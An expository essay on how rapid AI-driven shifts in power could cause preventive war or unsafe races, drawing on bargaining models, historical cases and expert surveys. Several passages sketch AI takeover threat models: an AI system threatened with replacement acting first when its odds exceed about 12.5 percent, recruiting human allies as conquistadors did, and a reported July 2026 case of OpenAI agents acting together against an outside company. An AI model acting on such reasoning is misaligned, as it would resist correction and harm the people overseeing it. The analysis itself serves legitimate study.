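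| Declining group's chance of winning today | Rising group sets the terms | Declining group sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 2.75 | no increase is enough |

A group that is already weak has little to lose by waiting. The danger of conflict is greatest while the declining group still has a good chance of winning.

Powell's general condition covers cases like those in the last column. Let M be what the rising side could secure by fighting now, M′ what it could secure by fighting next year, and δ the discount factor. Bargaining fails if

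δM′ − M > the amount that war would destroy

If the declining group starts with a 60 percent chance of winning, M is 3.2 and war would destroy 2. The rising group's chance of winning would have to jump from 40 percent to more than 72 percent in a year.

### How this applies to an AI lead

If one country's AI capability doubles every four months and another's every five, the ratio between them grows by about 52 percent a year. That growth rate is above the lower threshold for a starting chance of 0.6, but far below the higher one. Even if the follower stays exactly three months behind, the ratio rises almost fivefold when the doubling time drops from four months to one. If that drop happened within a year, the increase would pass both thresholds.

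These comparisons assume that strength in war rises in proportion to AI capability, and nobody knows whether it does. Armies also need ships, ammunition and people. If strength rose only with the square root of capability, the gap between the four-month and five-month countries would widen by 23 percent a year, which is below both thresholds.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) expected the main military effect of an intelligence explosion to come from faster development of new capabilities, not from putting AI into existing weapons. A country with slightly older drones can still defend itself, if necessary with nuclear weapons. But a rival only a few months behind could end up many generations of technology behind once the leader's progress speeds up. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of this size was much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed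 rival.

Being able to disarm a rival safely would also matter because the destruction war causes helps to keep the peace. In Powell's model, if the groups are very patient, preventive war occurs only if the chance of winning shifts by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it must exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers extremely destructive. An AI lead that let one side disarm the other with little destruction would therefore both shift power and remove much of the reason to avoid war.

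Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) challenge this line of argument by arguing that a theory of why wars start should also explain how they end. If a group fights because it fears its rival's future strength, the fighting has to remove that fear, and it is unclear how fighting could do this without destroying one side. An attack that delayed a rival's AI research by three months would leave the attacker with the same fear three months later.

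### Surprise, concessions and the cost of keeping up

Power can also shift because one side waits. Suppose two sides are equally strong, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, attacking first is worth 52 percent of it to each side, and no division gives both that much. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't build trust between them, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

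Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often reduces the range of possible deals, which makes secrecy or stubbornness more likely to lead to war. Cyberattacks give some advantage of this kind because they work best against weaknesses the defender hasn't yet found.

Bargaining can also go wrong when the sides are dividing a source of strength, such as high ground or advanced chips. Each concession weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Powell reports Fearon's later finding that this does not lead to war if small concessions change the balance of power only a little. A concession that changes the balance a lot can lead to war. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a single concession must shift the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Deals about chips may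 therefore be safer than deals about trained models, because a country can hand over chips in small lots, while anyone with a model's file has the whole model.

Rivals that stay equally strong can still end up at war if keeping up with each other costs too much. Suppose two groups each hold half the prize, and each must spend 0.15 a year on weapons to deter the other. Peace is worth 0.35 a year to each, or 3.5 in total. An even-odds war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, because the winner no longer has to arm. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Equal growth in AI could create the same pressure if each side had to spend more every year on chips and new models just to keep up with the other.

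### When a larger prize makes peace easier

Goals can differ without being opposed. If one group wants to farm the Earth and another wants to build in space, each can have everything it wants. Instability requires goals that compete for the same thing, and even then it depends on how much of it would satisfy each side.

Suppose AI makes the available resources a thousand times larger, and each of two groups needs only a hundredth of the new total to get nearly everything it cares about. An even split would satisfy both groups, while an even-odds war would give each only a one-half chance of being satisfied, even if it destroyed almost nothing. Goals that a limited amount of resources can almost completely satisfy are called resource-satiable. Bostrom used the idea to argue that rivals in AI should agree in advance to share the gains, since few people would value a thousand galaxies much more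 than one. Shulman applied it to AI systems in a 2010 paper. If a modest share would satisfy a system, it has less reason to gamble on seizing everything, provided that it can trust people to deliver the share.

Resource-satiable goals also make promises easier to keep, because a rising group that already has all it wants gains little by taking the last hundredth from its rival. It may still have a security reason to attack. If the group thinks its rival might attack later, destroying the rival could raise its chance of keeping its own share from 99 to 99.9 percent. A group that cared only about its own share would do this if it could win with almost no risk.

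Growth makes compromise harder when each side always wants more and the losses from war stay the same. Suppose each side values every unit of the prize equally and would lose 0.2 units by fighting. If the prize is 1 unit, the deals that both prefer to war span 40 percent of it. If the prize is 1,000 units, they span 0.04 percent, and a tiny disagreement about who would win is enough to eliminate them. This happens only if the damage stays small while the prize grows. A war that destroyed the data centres and factories behind the growth would do more damage as the prize got larger.

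Some groups gain nothing from getting only part of what they want. If a government needs 90 percent of the world's advanced chips to carry out its plans, offering it half will not dissuade it from gambling on a war. Fearon usually assumes that leaders dislike such gambles, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

Other goals cannot be shared at all. Only one country can be the most powerful, and two governments cannot each control the other. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could explain a war in principle, but thinks states can usually pay each other off or trade one issue for another. Powell points out that even when they cannot, they could hold a lottery for the prize. If one state would win a war 60 percent of the time, a lottery with the same odds gives both sides the same chances and destroys nothing. But the loser still has an army and may refuse to accept the result,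 so even when the prize is rank or control, the states need a way to make the loser keep its word.

### Racing without fighting

Rivals can endanger each other, and everyone else, without going to war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

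A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call e the teams' enmity. It is 0 if a team does not care who wins, and 1 if it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance at

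s = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. More enmity makes winning more valuable. More teams give each team a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, using the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
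|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. But when enmity is 0.5, the race is safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

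Adding teams can also make disaster less likely. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5, and µ is 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The chance of disaster then falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this version and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model shows that competition can lead to a disaster that every team wants to avoid, and that reducing enmity lowers the danger whatever the teams know. Its percentages are not forecasts, because the teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and face no regulator, and they know how much risk each cut in precautions adds, which real developers do not. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the same model fits any technology in which the first team to succeed gets most of the benefit and teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.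 It adds that a race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely.

### Why a treaty would be valuable and hard to enforce

Governments could agree to slow down AI development. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examines how AI differs from nuclear weapons, since people often cite failures to stop their spread as proof that controls on AI would fail too. Shulman and Armstrong later argued that states would gain more from an AI treaty than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to enforce.

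They think the gain would be larger because an intelligence explosion anywhere could threaten every state, either through an accident or by letting one country dominate the rest, whereas existing nuclear powers can still deter a new one.

Enforcement would be harder than for nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. AI research requires skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to watch both very closely across whole countries. Punishment might also come too late. Other states can impose sanctions on a country years after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that carried out an intelligence explosion in secret might be strong enough to withstand them, and the other states, like Fearon's gunslingers, might not get another chance to act.

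Inspection now looks somewhat easier than it did in 2011, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide. But if algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a treaty's limit on computing power would have to fall by two thirds each year to have the same effect.

A rising group can also reduce the danger on its own. Fearon notes that it may have an incentive to give away or limit some sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. In the worked case, the group would avoid war by holding growth in its relative strength below 34 percent a year, which it could do by sharing its AI systems or building fewer data centres. But its rival would need to verify the limit, and inspections might reveal the secrets behind the group's lead.

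Shulman and Armstrong also suggest that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone afterwards. This would solve the enforcement problem, but the other countries would have to trust the winners.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on deterrence rather than trust. They argue that a state that sees a rival about to dominate the world through AI will sabotage the rival's project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a military strike on data centres. Because each state can expect this, none can count on completing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes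 the leading AI powers' position.

Sabotage gives a declining group a less destructive option than war. Suppose the rival's progress would reduce the group's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. In the worked case, peace is then worth at most 3.9 to the group, compared with 4.8 for war. If sabotage reduces the group's payoff by 0.2 but keeps its chance of winning at 0.6, peace with sabotage is worth up to 5.1. A rival that foresees this may slow down to avoid the damage.

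Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must guess how close the rival is. It could start a needless conflict by overestimating the rival's progress, or act too late by underestimating it. Satellite pictures of data centres would not be enough to judge this, since much of the progress may come from better software on existing machines.

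Sabotage might also not delay a project for long enough. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the building where it was trained, and the researchers still know what they learned. A government whose data centres have just been disabled also cannot easily tell whether the attack is a limited warning or the start of a war. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a rising state a reason to slow down, but also reasons to hide its work, spread it over many sites and finish quickly.

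The threat of sabotage works best against a few large projects run by states that can find one another's facilities. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether very capable AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction. Sabotage between governments would do little to stop more people from gaining those means.

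### What role-playing exercises can add

Formal models leave out panic, pride and misunderstanding. In an exercise called Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies, and decide over several simulated years what to develop and whether to cooperate. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) described patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players made international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

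The trouble with agreements is what the commitment problem would predict, but the games are weak evidence that the real world would behave the same way. Their designers decide how much power each technology brings, so the games cannot test whether AI will bring it. Players lose nothing if a simulated war goes badly, and some may start one out of curiosity. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison in which, say, only half the groups could inspect each other's projects.

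Role-play is more useful for finding gaps in a plan. If a team means to pause its research but its rivals think the pause is a cover story, the players learn something they could not have learned from an equation that assumes perfectly informed states.

### Companies, factions and AI systems

Fearon and Powell wrote mainly about states, which have no court above them to enforce promises, while companies in the same country usually have one. Powell compares the bargaining problem to a contract dispute, in which both parties can save money through arbitration if the loser has to accept the result. A company that expects to fall behind can also buy shares in the leader or merge with it, and so benefit from growth it cannot match.

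The commitment problem is therefore weaker between companies, but the race model fits them well. They cannot go to war with each other, but they can test less and release sooner to get ahead. Courts no longer reduce the commitment problem if a company becomes too powerful for its government to control, or if the rivals are in countries that do not enforce each other's judgments.

Factions within a government can make conflict more likely. In Powell's model, a war that is bad for a country can be good for the faction in charge. Suppose the ruling faction takes 80 percent of whatever the country has and the opposition gets the rest. The rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in power if they make a deal with a foreign rival, and a 90 percent chance if they fight and win. The country has a 60 percent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 percent of a prize worth 1.

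The foreign rival would concede at most 0.68, of which the rulers expect 0.34 on average. They expect about 0.36 from war, so they fight, even though the whole country can expect only 0.48 from war, less than the 0.68 it could get from a settlement. The opposition could prevent the war by promising the rulers a larger share after a change of government, but it would have no reason to keep that promise. Control of AI systems could strengthen the rulers' incentive to fight if winning also gave them the means to stay in power.

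AI systems fit these models least well. A party to a bargain needs fairly stable goals and some concern for the future. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to fear a worse settlement next year. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that AI systems can act together against an outside company, but not that they have lasting goals to bargain over.

If a system did have lasting goals, it could easily be the declining side. Developers often replace a model within months, after which it may have no chance of getting its way. In the worked case, p would be 0 and peace would be worth at most 1, so the system would prefer to act now if its chance of success were above 12.5 percent. The real threshold would be lower, because nobody would offer an AI system the whole prize for a year. People could also be the declining side if they expected AI systems to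 become too strong to shut down.

Developers can shape an AI system's goals through training, an option no government has with a foreign rival. They could aim for goals that a small, safe share would satisfy, though they have no reliable way yet to check whether they succeeded. The system would also need a reason to believe people's promises, since a developer can delete or retrain it even after it has kept its side of a deal, and no court would hear its complaint.

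## Past cases in which one group pulled ahead

If the argument from growth to power is right, groups that pulled far ahead in the past should have gained new abilities, used them against others and alarmed their rivals. A few well-documented cases allow a rough check. The relevant facts in each are how large the lead was, whether the power was new in kind, whether the leader used it to dominate, and whether rivals attacked or caught up.

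### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés set out from Cuba for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Peru. Spain then ruled both regions for almost three centuries.

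The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue against a model of takeover he considers simplistic, in which one group must be stronger than everybody else combined (Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*). He thinks the Spaniards' weapons gave them only a modest advantage, because their enemies could kill armoured men and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He therefore attributes much of the Spaniards' success to diplomacy and experience. They had conquered other places before, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the people they attacked had never met such invaders.

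Critics answer that the few hundred Spaniards who invaded Mexico had local help. Commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, point out that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI system could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between people. That is a fair reply, but the case then shows only that a small group with a modest lead can take over a divided society. It is weak evidence about the group's chances against a united one. The local allies also expected to do well after the victory, but Spain ended up ruling them as well.

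The other objection is that disease helped the Spanish. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the smallpox that killed thousands in Tenochtitlan as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed. Kokotajlo replies in part that if a small force can conquer a population 10,000 times its size after disease has killed nine tenths of it, the force has still beaten 1,000 times its own number. His critics object that a society with so many dead also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than nine tenths. Both sides probably overstate the deaths at the time of the conquest, because the population took about a century to fall that far.

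Kokotajlo also points to the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand European soldiers at a time and no help from disease. But holding ports is far easier than ruling the states behind them, and Albuquerque's ships and guns suited the task unusually well.

Ships were also the part of Spanish power most clearly new in kind. They let Spain attack Mexico, which the Aztecs could not have done to Spain with any number of canoes. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but he recovered among his allies, and more men and supplies arrived by sea. The Aztec empire, by contrast, ended after one defeat. The Incas began to catch up. They learned to fight cavalry, besieged the Spaniards in Cusco in 1536 and kept an independent state in the mountains until 1572, but by then they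 could not drive the Spaniards out.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead built up over a century. The table gives the economic historian Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing. The early figures are rough, especially for China.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 32.8% |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.8% | 33.3% |
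| 1830 | 9.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 29.8% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 13.2% | 23.6% | 6.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 14.8% | 32.0% | 3.6% |

In 1839 China tried to stop British merchants from selling opium, and Britain went to war over it. In 1830 China's workshops had produced perhaps three times as much as Britain's factories and workshops, and China had many times Britain's population, but Britain won easily. Its steamships could travel up rivers against wind and current, towing sailing warships behind them. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crosses the Yangtze, and within weeks China accepted their terms. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

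Steam therefore gave Britain something close to a new kind of power. A larger sailing fleet could have blockaded the coast, but it would have struggled to get that far up the river in one season. Total output was a poor guide to who would win, because most of what China produced was useless against a steamship.

Britain did not try to govern China, though, and its share of world manufacturing never reached a quarter. It began its largest conquest, India, without an industrial lead. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's Robert Clive beat the ruler of Bengal after persuading the commander of the ruler's army to change sides, much as Cortés had relied on defectors.

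Other countries caught up mainly by copying. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of the machines, sailed to America in 1789 and built some there. Countries that had copied Britain later overtook it in new industries. The English chemist William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes.

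The United States passed Britain in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900 without a war. On Bairoch's figures, American manufacturing grew relative to Britain's by about 3.5 percent a year, a tenth of the yearly shift that made peace fail in the worked case from Powell's model. Britain also gave way in several disputes in the Americas instead of fighting while it was still ahead. Germany's rise ended in war, although by 1914 the German government was more worried about Russia's rise.

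### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

In 1914 Russia had about two and a half times as many people as Germany. It was using French loans to build railways towards the German border and planned, under its Great Programme, to enlarge its peacetime army by nearly 40 percent by 1917. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy describes the logic of such wars as "better now than later" and finds it in historians' accounts of many decisions to fight.

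Russia was expected to gain more soldiers and faster trains, neither of which was a new kind of power. But faster trains could make the German war plan useless, because it relied on beating France in about six weeks, before Russia was ready to fight. A modest improvement in Russian railways could therefore greatly worsen Germany's prospects.

Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to make their country a world power, had considered a major war since at least 1912 and used the crisis of July 1914 to start one. Gerhard Ritter replied that they acted defensively, misjudged the risks and let military timetables push them into war. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility across several governments, each of which underestimated the danger. All three views are consistent with Moltke's fear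 being genuine.

Fear of Russian growth was probably not enough by itself to make Germany go to war in 1914. Germany had a much better chance in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution, but did not attack. Bairoch estimates that Russia's share of world manufacturing fell from 8.8 to 8.2 percent between 1900 and 1913, while Germany's rose.

The army's planned growth, about 12 percent a year, was also slow by the bargaining models' standards, and it was slower still relative to the German army, which was growing too. Peace failed at 34 percent in the worked case, and would fail at 20 percent if war destroyed nothing. Both thresholds assume larger concessions than any Russian government could have made. Even so, the military balance alone probably doesn't explain why Germany took the risk in 1914. The murder of the Austrian heir, the promise of support to Austria-Hungary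 and the hope that Russia or Britain would stay out are also part of the explanation.

Nobody can say whether Moltke's forecast was right. The Russian state collapsed in 1917, the year its new army should have been ready.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949. This is the clearest case of one group alone holding a new kind of power. The arsenal was small at first, according to official figures that the US government kept secret for decades.

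| Year | American atomic bombs | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | 9 | The Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet blockade of Berlin begins |
| 1949 | 170 | The first Soviet test |

The arsenal was even weaker than these numbers suggest. In 1947 the bombs were stored as parts that took specialists days to assemble, and few aircraft could carry them.

Whether the early atomic arsenal was a new kind of power depends on its size. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done the damage that one aircraft did to Hiroshima. By that estimate, thirteen atomic bombs equalled 2,860 bomber flights, about as many as American crews flew against Japan in a few weeks of 1945. But a defender who shoots down nine out of ten bombers will stop an ordinary bombing campaign and may still fail to stop an atomic one,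 because one bomber getting through may be enough. Once the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs, no realistic number of ordinary bombers could have done the same damage in a few days.

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote after the war that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. Von Neumann favoured attacking early. Such calls continued into the 1950s, after the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

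The strongest argument against attacking was that it might not work. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. The officers expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. They did not expect surrender, and they thought Soviet troops could still overrun Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and still won. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post made the same point in reply to another commenter, who thought the bomb could have given the United States world domination. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group within it could easily have done so.

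American leaders also objected to preventive war on political and moral grounds. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, rejected it partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In a radio address that September, President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

American officials also thought they had more time. Shortly before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA estimated that it would most likely happen in mid-1953, about four years later than it did. By the time the United States had enough bombs for the plan that Harmon's committee studied, its monopoly was ending.

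In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to control atomic energy by agreement. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then agree on controls. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

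The dispute over order was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. A better plan might still have failed, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and neither government trusted the other.

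The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design, and historians usually credit them with saving a year or two. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke date the American weapons programme from 1942 and the Soviet one from 1943. Even with stolen plans, the Soviet lag grew from about one year at the start to four years by its first test. The Soviet Union was fighting for its survival during much of that time and had to find its own uranium.

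The American nuclear monopoly brought less influence than the United States had hoped. In 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin and kept them closed for almost a year, even though the United States was the only nuclear power. The United States responded by supplying the city with transport planes. The Soviet Union did not shoot them down, and the bomb may have been one reason. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) examines why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them.

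Later evidence on nuclear threats is mixed. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear states were no better than others at forcing opponents to give in. A research memo published by the Stanton Foundation, based on fifty-four nuclear crises, reports a strong link between having the larger arsenal and winning. These results can both be true. Nuclear weapons may be of little use for making a country hand something over, because the threat is hard to believe, but may still make the weaker side more cautious once a crisis has begun.

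### What larger samples add

Single cases can't show how often a rising power provokes an attack. Measuring this across many countries is difficult because, as 1914 illustrates, leaders act on the future they expect, while records of armies and factories show only the present. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used the predictions in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it.

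That directly supports the commitment problem, and because it uses predicted power, it is better evidence than a simple comparison of who grew and who fought. But the predictions come from a model, and leaders may have expected something else. Bairoch's figures would have given a forecaster in 1913 little reason to think that Russian industry was about to overtake Germany's.

Nuclear programmes offer a narrower test because success changes a country's power suddenly. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter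 them.

In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated the effect of past violent conflict between the two states at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. These numbers are on the model's own scale, not changes in probability. Past violence fairly clearly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues got the same figure from the original data and code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the finding on new cases.

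Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, most during wars that had started for other reasons. Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway, which supplied the German nuclear programme, delayed production by a few months in 1943. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without being at war with either country. Every targeted country that lacked nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies had also worked on a bomb. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, after Fuhrmann wrote, fit the same pattern, in which the target is an old enemy with an authoritarian government.

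Many more attacks nearly happened. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. President Kennedy considered attacking the Chinese programme, possibly with nuclear weapons, and the United States held back partly because of the military consequences. This seems to conflict with the statistical finding that fear of retaliation does not deter attacks. The most likely explanation is that such consequences matter in particular cases, but their effect is hard to measure across sixty years of data.

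Sobek, Foster and Robison also find that nuclear programmes lead to armed conflict, because rivals have time and reason to settle old disputes by force before the weapon is ready. Rivals have less time if the bomb is completed in secret or inspections come too late. In all these studies, growing power is most dangerous between states that are already enemies. Britain, France and China built their bombs without being attacked, though China twice came close.

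### Few cases and slow growth

Wars are rare, which limits any study of this kind. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) works with seventy-nine major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, about one every two years worldwide. Only a handful involved a great power that expected a rival to overtake it. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare", so the least data exists for the kind of shift that the singularity argument is about.

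A list of famous takeovers also leaves out failed expeditions, so it makes a modest lead look more reliable than it was. Kokotajlo argues that three spectacular conquerors from one small corner of Europe cannot be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, landed there in 1539 with about as many men as Cortés had taken to Mexico. He died three years later without conquering anything.

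Theory gives some reason to worry about shifts in power that have no historical precedent. In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but mild one. Many people would describe an intelligence explosion as unlikely but extreme. The paper's historical test covers only its separate claim about interest on government debt.

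Growth was also far slower in nearly all these cases. The exception is the American nuclear arsenal, which grew 85-fold in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months. Britain's share of world manufacturing took roughly thirty years to double, even at its fastest. Slow growth gave governments time to negotiate and gave followers time to copy machines, train engineers and steal plans. Being four years behind mattered less for the Soviet Union because the bomb it was copying had changed little in that time. If a leader's AI systems doubled in capability every four months, a follower on the same path four years behind would face systems about 4,000 times as capable as its own.

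## What experts and governments expect

No intelligence explosion has happened, and no past rivalry changed as fast as the theory allows. Governments that want to prepare therefore rely heavily on expert opinion. Experts give dates that are decades apart, partly because survey designers have asked them different questions.

### How the question changes the answer

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Grace and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that slightly more than half of those asked saw at least about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, but fewer than half thought the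 chance was better than about even.

The argument starts with AI already doing the research, so a respondent could agree with it and still expect no explosion this century. The dates in the same survey also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

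The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of their field in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median forecast among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, is 2047.

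An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent, so "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is a misleading summary. The question also concerns what AI can do, and an expert could expect AGI in 2050 without expecting it to set off an intelligence explosion.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees included seven people at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

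That figure is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven through their publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. People who study an idea, or who will spend an hour discussing it, probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

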